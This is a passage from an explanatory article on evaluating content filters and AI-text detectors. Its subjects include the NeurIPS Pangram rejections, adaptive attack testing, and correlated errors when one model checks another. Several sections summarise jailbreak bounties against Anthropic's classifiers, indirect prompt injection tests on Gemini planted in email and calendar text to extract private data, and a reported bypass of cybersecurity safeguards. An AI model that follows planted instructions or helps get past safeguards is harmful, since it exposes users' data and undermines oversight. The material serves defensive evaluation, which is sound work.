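Choosing 100-word windows lowered the share of submissions scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%, and lowered recall on the synthetic papers at that threshold from 100% to 70%.

Ten papers are too few to measure recall, since the 95% interval for seven out of ten runs from 35% to 93%. The synthetic papers were probably also easier to recognise than real ones, because they came from one system and contained no human writing. All ten scored 100% with default windows, as did 273 submissions. If 70% of those submissions had stayed above 90% with the smaller windows, as the synthetic papers did, about 191 would have scored that high, but only about 123 papers in the whole track did. The gap is probably because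 many of the 273 mixed human and AI writing, though with only ten synthetic papers for comparison it could be chance.

The authors whom NeurIPS rejected need to know the false positive rate at 100-word windows, rather than recall. The organisers published control results only for the default window size, though rerunning the 159 control papers with the smaller windows would have taken little effort.

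A shorter window could raise or lower the rate. It gives Pangram less text, so Pangram may misread individual windows more often. But a paper gets a high score only if Pangram misreads most of its windows, and shorter windows mean there are more of them. Saha and colleagues, who comment directly on the NeurIPS decisions, point out that most of their reviews fit into a single default window. Their 3% is therefore an error rate per window. If errors were independent, a paper that AI had only polished would almost never have half its windows flagged, so their findings need not contradict the rejections.

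They add that the errors may not be independent, because one author's style runs through the whole paper. Suppose Pangram misclassifies 90% of the windows of one author in a hundred, and 2% of everyone else's. The average error rate is then 2.9% per window. Independent errors at that rate would cause practically no wrong rejections, but in this example 1% of authors would get a score of around 90%, so a track of 969 human-written papers would have about ten wrong rejections. The average rate per window is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The FAccT controls can in principle, because they are whole papers, but a sample of 159 would include no such author about 20% of the time.

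The amount of text may also change the verdict. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer describes Pangram labelling part of an essay as AI-written but giving the whole essay a different verdict. He could also change the verdict on a passage by placing it inside other text. These are one writer's informal trials, so they don't give an error rate, but they are a reason to test the detector at the exact settings that will be used to make decisions.

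In one experiment, the organisers took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT 5.5 edit or replace it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages that GPT 5.5 had edited in ways the organisers considered permissible, from proofreading to translation. It flagged the clearly forbidden ones, such as passages written from a one-sentence plan.

This shows that Pangram responds to the right kind of difference. But with no flags in ten passages, the false positive rate could still be as high as 26%. If the true rate for polished text were the 3.1% that Saha and colleagues found, ten passages would produce no flags 73% of the time. The experiment also used only one model, which was from OpenAI. In the peer review study, Pangram made fewer errors on text polished by OpenAI's GPT-5 than on text polished by each of the other four models.

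### The 178 rejections

NeurIPS combined the scores with other evidence.

| Decision | Score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 90% or more | none | 77 |
| Rejected | 80% or more | the author submitted several single-author papers, at least one with such a score, or one of the authors had another paper rejected | 79 |
| Rejected | 50% or more | the authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | 22 |
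| Asked for evidence | 80% to 90% | none | 123 |

The first three groups make up the 178 rejections (18.4% of submissions) that authors could not normally appeal. For the other 123 submissions, authors could save their papers by documenting how they had written them.

The 12.7% figure is uncertain because NeurIPS gives it for two groups that can't overlap: the papers that scored at least 90% with 100-word windows, and the 123 papers asked for evidence, which scored below 90%. Since 12.7% of 969 is 123, the groups would be about the same size. That is possible if about 46 of the papers scoring at least 90% are among the 79 rejected with further evidence. But the organisers don't explain the match, and a copying error could also have produced it.

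The organisers' case for their decisions is reasonable. They announced the rule in advance and chose a window size that cut the number of very high scores by more than two thirds. About 600 papers scored at least 50% with these windows, and the organisers took no action against about half. They also argue that it's often impossible to tell authors who use AI heavily but responsibly from those who don't, and that the research community shouldn't bear the burden of sorting them out.

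The further conditions are weaker evidence than they look. For the 22 papers rejected at 50%, a declaration of no AI use had lowered the rejection threshold from 90%. An author who wrote every word would truthfully make that declaration, and would then be more likely to be rejected if Pangram misread their style. The declaration does rule out permitted copy-editing, which may have been the organisers' reasoning, but the paper could still have been flagged because the declaration was false or because the detector was wrong. Only the detector's own score favours a false declaration over a detector error.

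Another rejected paper by the same author is similarly weak evidence. If Pangram's score caused that rejection too, the detector could have misclassified the author's style both times. An unusual number of single-author papers is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the detector.

In *Pangram is not an oracle*, Emily (2026) objects to similar circularity in the literary world. Pangram announced on its website that AI was writing prize-winning fiction, with only its own scores for the stories as evidence. She also criticises the company for publishing some case studies that report only misses and others only false positives. One found no false positives in 25,996 student essays, across all subgroups by ethnicity, disability and English learner status. Emily finds this suspect because perfect results often come from a faulty test or from test data that leaked into training.

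A result of zero isn't that strange, because at the company's claimed rate of one error in 10,000, a test on this many essays would produce no errors about 7% of the time, and more often if the true rate is lower. Her objection is stronger when the result is applied to other writers. A conference can learn little from student essays about how the detector handles researchers who draft in Chinese and translate, and NeurIPS published no error rates by language background or any other author group.

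NeurIPS put the burden of proof on authors. It asked for an online version history with a checkpoint before the use of AI, one after the heaviest AI edits, and the final paper, plus an analysis showing that AI had added no new substance. It said it might consider well-motivated equivalents. Someone who used no AI and wrote in a single local file might find such evidence much harder to provide than someone who edited with AI and kept every draft.

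### Flags that people check

ICLR, another machine learning conference, also ran detectors in 2026, but only to flag suspicious papers for area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing. It allowed AI use if authors disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. ICLR said it would act only if the area chairs found concrete evidence, such as false claims or references to papers that don't exist.

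ICLR treated reviews in the same way. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) says it ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The chairs weighed this along with everything else about the review's quality. Emi's analysis had labelled 21% of the conference's reviews fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues think that figure probably includes many reviews with real human input, since Pangram gave the same label to more than nine in ten reviews that a model had expanded from a person's own points.

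Invented references were easier to check. ICLR's software extracted each reference and searched for it in bibliographic databases and on the web. It made many false flags, for example when authors had translated the title of a non-English paper into English. Errors of this kind fall on one group of senders and barely change the average error rate. Area chairs looked at the flagged references first, then the programme chairs checked all of them, so at least three people saw each flagged paper. Authors could appeal after a rejection. ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, also had experts confirm each invented citation that its software found.

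Human checking works well here because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. It would work less well for the NeurIPS rule, because nobody can tell for certain who wrote a sentence by reading it, and a chair who knows that Pangram flagged a paper may just agree. ICLR also didn't publish how many of its flags turned out to be wrong, which would have given the precision of its reference checker.

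*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) caught reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to, with a method that almost entirely avoided the transfer problem. In each paper, ICML placed an instruction, invisible to human readers, for language models to include two particular phrases in the review. It drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion.

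A person who wrote a review without AI could include both phrases only by coincidence. Because the phrases were drawn at random, the probability of that can be calculated regardless of the reviewer's style, topic or native language. ICML estimates a 0.0001 chance of even one wrong flag among all the reviews under this policy. People also checked each of the 795 flagged reviews. There is no such guarantee for recall, because although most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in trials, a reviewer could remove it or edit the phrases out. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, helped develop the method and co-wrote the study by Saha and colleagues.

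### Sampling the actual stream

Few filters can use a trick like ICML's. For the rest, the remedy is to test the filter on a random, human-labeled sample of the stream it will screen, with the same version, window size and threshold that will apply to real decisions. Such a sample reflects the stream's mixture of topics, styles and senders, so the filter's average performance on it estimates its average performance on the stream.

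The labels have to record whether each item breaks the rule. For a moderation filter, a reviewer can decide this by reading the comment. For a rule about authorship, NeurIPS could have requested version histories from a random sample of all authors and had assessors judge them without knowing the papers' scores. It collected them only from authors whose papers scored between 80% and 90%, so they can't be used to calculate the track's false positive rate or to determine how many of the 77 papers rejected on score alone were human-written.

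Some authors won't have kept their drafts. The tester can count them all as violators, then all as compliant, to get the range that contains the true rate. If 30 of 100 authors send nothing, that range is too wide to be of much use, so it helps to announce the request before people start writing. The tester can also pay people from each sender group to write a short text under observation. These controls provide human text in today's style that no detector has trained on, although paid writers may not write like real submitters.

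A random sample of the whole stream can contain too few items from small groups. The tester should stratify the sample by language and sender group, and report the error rates for each. To show that the false positive rate in one group is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 non-target items from that group with none wrongly flagged. Measuring recall also requires enough target items from the same group.

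Five languages would need 1,500 non-target items for the false positive rates alone. The NeurIPS track had only 969 submissions, so even with perfect labels, they could have shown a rate below 1% in at most three groups. If a group has only 50 non-target items and the filter flags none of them, its false positive rate could still be almost 6%. The organisation can let the filter point out suspicious items from such a group, but has too little evidence to let it reject them on its own.

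## Testing against senders who adapt to the filter

When a filter blocks a spam message, the sender can change it and try again. A sample of the existing stream doesn't capture this, so recall on a fixed test set is an upper estimate of recall against senders who retry. Their first attempt may look just like the test items, and each further attempt can only increase their chance of getting through.

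Suppose a filter catches 98% of the target items in a test, so an attempt has a 2% chance of passing. If a sender makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

If an item counts as caught only when every attempt to send it fails, recall is 36% at 50 attempts and 10% at 114.

Real attempts are rarely independent, which can make the decline slower or faster. The table shows recall in three invented cases.

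| Chance of passing | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every item on every attempt | 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 50% per attempt for 4% of items, zero for the rest | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| 2% at first, rising by one point per attempt as the sender learns | 98% | 51% | almost 0% |

A test with one attempt per item gives 98% in all three cases, so it doesn't show whether a filter will keep working once senders adapt to it.

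How many attempts a sender gets depends on the setting. A platform that suspends accounts after a few violations limits the attempts from each account. A conference has less control, because authors who can buy access to the same detector can check their drafts as often as they like before submitting. Adaptive testing matters least in a lawsuit, where most of the documents existed before anyone chose a filter.

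### How to run an adaptive test

Much of the method comes from research on image classifiers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise anyone testing a defence to first state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Otherwise, the defence's owner can dismiss any bad result by saying the defence wasn't meant for that kind of attacker.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. It allows defenders to keep something secret only if they can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. A filter's threshold may fail the second condition, since every decision gives senders some information about it.

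For a filter, the test could run as follows:

1. The organisation fixes the filter's version, threshold and surrounding software, and doesn't change them during the test.
2. It chooses a set of target items and defines success. An altered item must pass the filter and still do what its sender wanted, so an advertisement that no longer advertises anything doesn't count.
3. Testers who know how the filter works try to get each item through. They see the result of each attempt and adapt the next one, up to a fixed budget of attempts, hours or money.
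4. The organisation scores each item by its worst result. If any attempt succeeded, the filter missed the item.
5. It plots recall against effort, and states what the testers knew and what they spent.
6. After every change to the filter, it repeats the old attacks and lets the testers adapt again.

Scoring by item matters when different approaches work on different items. If three testers each get a different 10% of the items through, recall is 70%, because a sender can use whichever approach works. Using only the best tester's result would give 90%.

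The precision of the result depends on the number of items, not the number of attempts. If testers make 50 attempts at each of 60 items and all 3,000 fail, the true recall at that level of effort could still be as low as about 95%, by the rule of three. The curve also depends on the testers' skill, because more skilled people might have succeeded sooner. Carlini and colleagues suggest extending the curve until attacks always succeed, since a curve that flattens early may just mean that the attack is faulty. If that is too expensive for a filter, the organisation should at least report the level of effort at which the budget ran out.

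Giving testers more information than real senders would have speeds up their search for ways past the filter. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let government testers see its classifiers' scores directly, and says this helped them refine their attacks.

### Adaptive tests that were still too weak

Researchers took the advice but found it hard to follow. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. Almost all had been published with adaptive tests, but the team got past all thirteen, usually with simpler attacks than the original tests had used. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated. In late 2025, stronger tests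 also defeated many published defences for language models.

Google's Gemini team automates much of its testing because people couldn't keep up with new model versions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of whether text planted in a user's email or calendar can make the model hand over private data. The team tried three automated search methods against eight defences, four of them classifiers. In the non-adaptive test, it used these methods to develop attacks on an undefended model, then tried the attacks on the defended one. In the adaptive test, it developed the attacks with the defence already in place.

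The adaptive attacks did at least as well as the attacks developed without the defence in 16 of the 24 combinations, and worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defences in those eight gave the search methods poor feedback without stopping a good attack. A tester should run both kinds of test and keep whichever result is worse for the defence. The eight cases also support Tramèr and colleagues' point, since an automated method can fail for reasons that only a person would notice. Automation seems most useful for retesting after each change, with people designing new attacks when the defence is new.

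The team then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But attacks developed with the three search methods against the new model succeeded 94.6%, 59.6% and 0% of the time in a scenario involving calendar events. The 51% average understates the risk because an attacker needs only the best method. A tester who had tried only the third method would have seen no successful attacks.

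The difference between 18% and 94.6% overstates the effect of adapting, because 18% covers many attack texts and several scenarios, while 94.6% is for the best text in one scenario. In an email scenario, the best adaptive result was 53.6%, down from 99.8% for the older model, so the training did help. Still, Shi and colleagues say that the fixed set alone would have misled them about how robust the model was.

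Their results also show why the report should include the cost of developing an attack. A highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to develop. A defence that raises this to $10,000 may be enough against spammers, who need each message to be cheap, even if it wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

### Machine-generated test items

People can't write enough target items to cover every rule, so testers often have a language model write them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic does this for filters that screen conversations with its models. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software then produces variants that keep the meaning but change the form.

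Anthropic used these items mainly to train the filters. For testing, it built a separate set that included 5,681 attempts based on methods absent from the training variants. Without this separation, the test would mostly measure how well the filter handled attempts like those it was trained on. Anthropic also removed attempts that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safeguards, since blocking them would not be evidence that the filter works.

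A model can produce thousands of items in an hour, but many will be near-copies. Suppose a tester generates 10,000 items from 20 templates and the filter catches them all. If the items were independent, the tester could be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 0.03%. But if items from the same template always get the same result, there are only 20 independent results, and the tester can be 95% confident only that the filter misses less than 14% of new templates.

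Most cases lie somewhere in between. A standard approximation is

effective number of items = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where n is the number of items, m is the number per template, and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With a correlation of only 0.2, the 10,000 items are worth about 99 independent ones. Writing another 10,000 from the same templates would add almost nothing, but doubling the number of templates would double the effective number. Carlini and colleagues give similar advice about attacks, warning that several nearly identical ones are less useful than two that really differ.

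The tester should therefore report results by template or method, and check a sample of the items by hand to confirm that they break the rule. Even varied items may be unusually easy for the filter to catch if a related model wrote them.

### Harmless near-misses

A filter can catch every attack by blocking everything, so the test also needs permitted items that closely resemble forbidden ones. Anthropic's constitution for chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry.

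Near-misses can account for most of a filter's wrong flags while barely affecting its overall false positive rate. In the earlier example of 100,000 items, the filter wrongly flagged 990 of the 99,000 non-targets. Suppose 2,000 of those non-targets are near-misses. If the filter flags 30% of them and 0.4% of the rest, its overall false positive rate is still 1%. If the organisation tightens the filter after an attack and the rate for near-misses doubles to 60%, the overall rate rises only to 1.6%, but precision falls from 48% to 36%, assuming the filter catches no more of the ordinary targets than before.

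In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested two widely used guardrails, filters that screen requests before a language model answers them. They used 100 harmful requests, 100 ordinary harmless ones, and 100 harmless ones selected because they were hard to classify. The percentages below follow from the differences they report.

| Share blocked | Harmful | Harmless but hard | Ordinary harmless |
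|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 10% | 1% |

WildGuard looks better on the harmful requests alone, but it blocked more than three quarters of the hard harmless ones. These rates are useful for comparing filters, or versions of one filter, on the same items. They shouldn't be applied to real traffic, where such requests are presumably much rarer.

The tester has to decide in advance what counts as a wrong flag. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it considers probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Its published categories range from prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, through two levels of "dual use" to benign uses, such as debugging. A tester could report the share of requests blocked in each category to show how much harmless work the safety margin blocks.

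### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its classifiers, covering attacks that people were paid to attempt and refusals on real traffic. The attacks are jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to give answers that its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which each work on most questions in a dangerous area such as chemical weapons.

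Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, together spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They knew the system's architecture and learned which of their submitted answers had succeeded. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

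The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for practical use. The paper's figure of only a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals, or about 19 more in 5,000 real conversations, belongs to a later system. In the paper, that system faced only automated attacks, and it cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. The two best-known results therefore don't show that one system was both hard to break and rarely wrong about harmless requests.

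In a separate public challenge, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with a protected model. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how the next generation of the system performed both on live traffic and against paid testers. In December 2025, it ran on live traffic in shadow mode, recording its decisions without acting on them, and flagged 0.05% of queries. The testers spent about 1,736 hours on some 198,000 attempts to get past it. They found one serious vulnerability, which drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions, but no universal jailbreak.

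| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads request and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| First two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and the bounty rules also changed between some of the tests. The final version is probably an improvement, particularly since it needs far less computing power, but the paid attacks alone don't establish that it is harder to break.

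Results also depend heavily on who does the testing. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the first two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic describes the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, however, their version of the previous generation refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system flagged. Some of those flagged queries may have been harmful, so the share of traffic wrongly refused is at most 0.05%. Finding the true share would require human labels for a sample of the flagged queries.

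The same applies to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. When its classifiers flag a request, a less capable model answers instead. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions, a figure that includes justified blocks. SC Media reports that testers in a public bounty programme made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal one.

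Within days of the release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the method exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The 99% is recall on one known method, so, like Gemini's 18%, it is weak evidence of what happens when attackers adapt to the new version.

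Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a change in the opposite direction. In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful content, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced recall. After a change in either direction, the organisation needs new results for both attacks and near-misses.

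### Refusals the model would have made anyway

Even a well-designed attack test can credit the filter with refusals it didn't make. When a guardrail screens requests to a language model, either the guardrail or the model can refuse a harmful request, and a published safety figure usually combines the two. Zhang and colleagues separated them in their August 2026 study. When a guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the request never reaches the model. The researchers could therefore count the guardrail's blocks by searching for that exact message, and use a language model to identify the other refusals.

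They ran WildGuard with two models in three settings, using 100 requests each time. The guardrail's share is its blocks divided by all refusals.

| What the guardrail could read | Guardrail's blocks | Model's refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful text | 0 | all | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

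The last setting can occur only in a test, if the software stores both the plain and disguised versions of a request and passes the plain one to the guardrail by mistake. In real use, a guardrail never receives the plain version. Zhang and colleagues looked for this mistake in other published test software. They found several designs that would make it easy, but no other published results inflated by it.

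The number of requests a guardrail blocks can overstate how many harmful answers it prevents, because the model might have refused many of those requests itself or given a useless answer. Measuring the guardrail's effect requires a matched control run of the same requests without it. In the realistic setting, the guardrail blocked 28 to 30 requests out of 100, but harmful answers fell by only 9 to 20 compared with the control, so many of the blocked requests must have been ones that would have failed anyway. One of the four reductions was not statistically significant. With access to the plain requests, the guardrail reduced harmful answers by 38 to 59.

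Sharma and colleagues included a control of this kind when they replayed a sample of the attacks on their prototype. 14% of the attacks succeeded against the ordinary model without classifiers, and 0.5% succeeded with both classifiers. That reduction is large, but the classifiers shouldn't be credited with stopping 99.5% of the attacks, because most of them failed without the classifiers too.

A platform can use the same control when its filter works alongside other safeguards, such as spam checks or limits on new accounts. In a test environment, it can send the same items through the system twice, once with the filter on and once with it off. If the other safeguards alone stop 80% of the items and the full system stops 90%, adding the filter stops another 10% of the items, however many it flagged.

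## When the filter and the content come from similar models

Language models now write many of the comments, papers and bug reports that arrive for screening, and the filter is often a language model too. The two models may be closely related. Developers train their models on overlapping parts of the public internet, and many companies adapt the same few base models for their own products. A developer also tends to reuse data and methods from one model to the next.

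Suppose a model that looks for security holes reports a buffer overflow that can't happen because an earlier line of the program checks the length of the input. A filter should reject this report, but if it runs on a related model, it may overlook the same line and let the report through.

How serious this is depends on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Models make mistakes on the same items.
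- Models favour their own output.
- A filter misses more target items when a related model wrote them.

There is strong evidence that models share mistakes, mixed evidence that they favor their own output, and only indirect evidence that a filter misses more in content from its own model family. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, two models might fail on the same hard reports regardless of who wrote them, and a filter built on either model would then miss as many reports from other families as from its own.

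### Mistakes on the same items

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
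| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On Hugging Face, agreement was 7.6 percentage points higher for models with the same base architecture and 6.6 points higher for models from the same company. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Pairs of accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when the two models came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' deviations from human ratings were strongly correlated.

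Models from different companies can be alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

The agreement expected from random wrong answers is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models agree on answers that are marked wrong. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarity between the models.

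Measuring how often two filters agree when both are wrong doesn't work if they can only flag or pass an item. Each item has only one wrong decision, so the result is always 100%. A tester needs to know how often both filters are wrong about the same item, compared with chance.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define a chance-adjusted similarity that can do this:

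similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. The full measure, for multiple-choice questions, uses the probability each model gives to each answer, but the calculation is simpler for yes-or-no decisions. Two filters that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A similarity of 0 means their errors are independent, and 1 means their decisions are identical. When two filters have the same error rate, the similarity equals the correlation between their errors. A tester who cares about misses should compute the similarity on target items only, or the far more numerous harmless items will dominate the result.

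Goel and colleagues applied the full measure to 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate groups were more similar. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. These models are well behind today's. If the trend has continued, current models make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes are ones that other models also make.

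*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026), a forecasting study, reports an even higher figure. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The error on each question was the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers had probably been in the training data barely changed the result.

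However, both models' errors are measured against the same outcome, which pushes the correlation up. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, so the models, at 0.77, do seem unusually alike, but that figure isn't an estimate of how strongly two filters' misses correlate.

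### What shared mistakes cost

An organisation may run two filters and flag an item if either one flags it. A target item then gets through only if both miss it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models making the same yes-or-no error:

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. For two filters that each miss 10% of target items, the formula gives these results.

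| Correlation between misses | Targets that both miss | Share of one filter's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | 21% |

At a correlation of 0.25, more than three times as many targets get through as an operator assuming independence would expect. At 0.77, the second filter catches few targets that the first one misses.

The same arithmetic applies when one model writes and another checks. Suppose the writing model gets 10% of its claims wrong, and the filter would misjudge 10% of the same claims. If their errors are independent, the filter passes 10% of the writer's mistakes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, it passes about a third. This reasoning applies when the filter is meant to catch mistakes, as with bogus bug reports and faulty papers. Spam or abuse that someone asked a model to write is different, because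 the writing model did what its user wanted.

Gorbett and colleagues measured joint errors in 15 models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged whether fixed claims from five datasets were true. They read each model's judgement both from its yes-or-no output and with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. They hoped the activations might reveal errors that the outputs did not.

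With the number of "true" verdicts held equal, pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims when the verdicts were read from their outputs, and 9.1% when they were read from the models' internals with one type of probe. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the outputs.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39. The formula that discounts near-copies of test items also works for judges, and gives

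9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

### Whether models favour their own output

The best-known evidence of self-preference in a setting like filtering comes from hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models produce new versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was widespread. Each model then compared its own version with the human one. After controls for quality, the measured bias towards the model's own version ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

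Preferences between models were much less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own résumés over those of two other models. GPT-4o had a bias of over 80% against human-written résumés but showed no consistent preference for its own over other models', so it may favour machine-polished prose in general. Applicants who write their own résumés would be at a disadvantage either way, but if the preference is general, switching to another developer's filter wouldn't necessarily remove it.

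Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identify another explanation for many findings of self-preference. A model that got a question wrong may also judge answers to it badly, and may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To test this, they took cases where a judge compared its own wrong answer with a better one, and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge picks the substitute just as often, it isn't favouring itself.

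They applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. One of the four was *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which had already tried to separate bias from quality by subtracting an outside judgement of each answer from the judge's own score. Some self-preference remained, including about half of the effect for Gemma 2 9B on one dataset.

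If a filter passes bad content mainly because it can't solve the underlying problem, the operator needs a more capable filter, and its model family matters less. Knowing which model wrote an item may also bias the filter. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know the source. Labelling an item as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had produced it. An operator can therefore remove some of the risk by deleting any mention of an item's author before the filter reads it.

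A difference in quality can easily look like favouritism, as it did in a study of conference reviews. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. At one conference, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. But AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers generally, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. Once the researchers controlled for paper quality, the apparent favouritism disappeared.

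*LLM-REVal* (2025), by contrast, found in a simulation that AI reviewers gave papers written by AI higher scores than matched human papers. Two people then judged each of the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of AI. They preferred the human paper in 57% of their judgements and the AI paper in 33%. These judgements are weak evidence about typical papers, because there were only 30 of them and the most extreme pairs are where a reviewer is most likely to have overrated the AI paper.

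### Content from the filter's own family

A filter can treat a related model's writing differently without recognising its own. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had models from four families choose between pairs of answers, 9,312 times in all. No model judged its own answers, but some judged answers from smaller or larger models in the same family.

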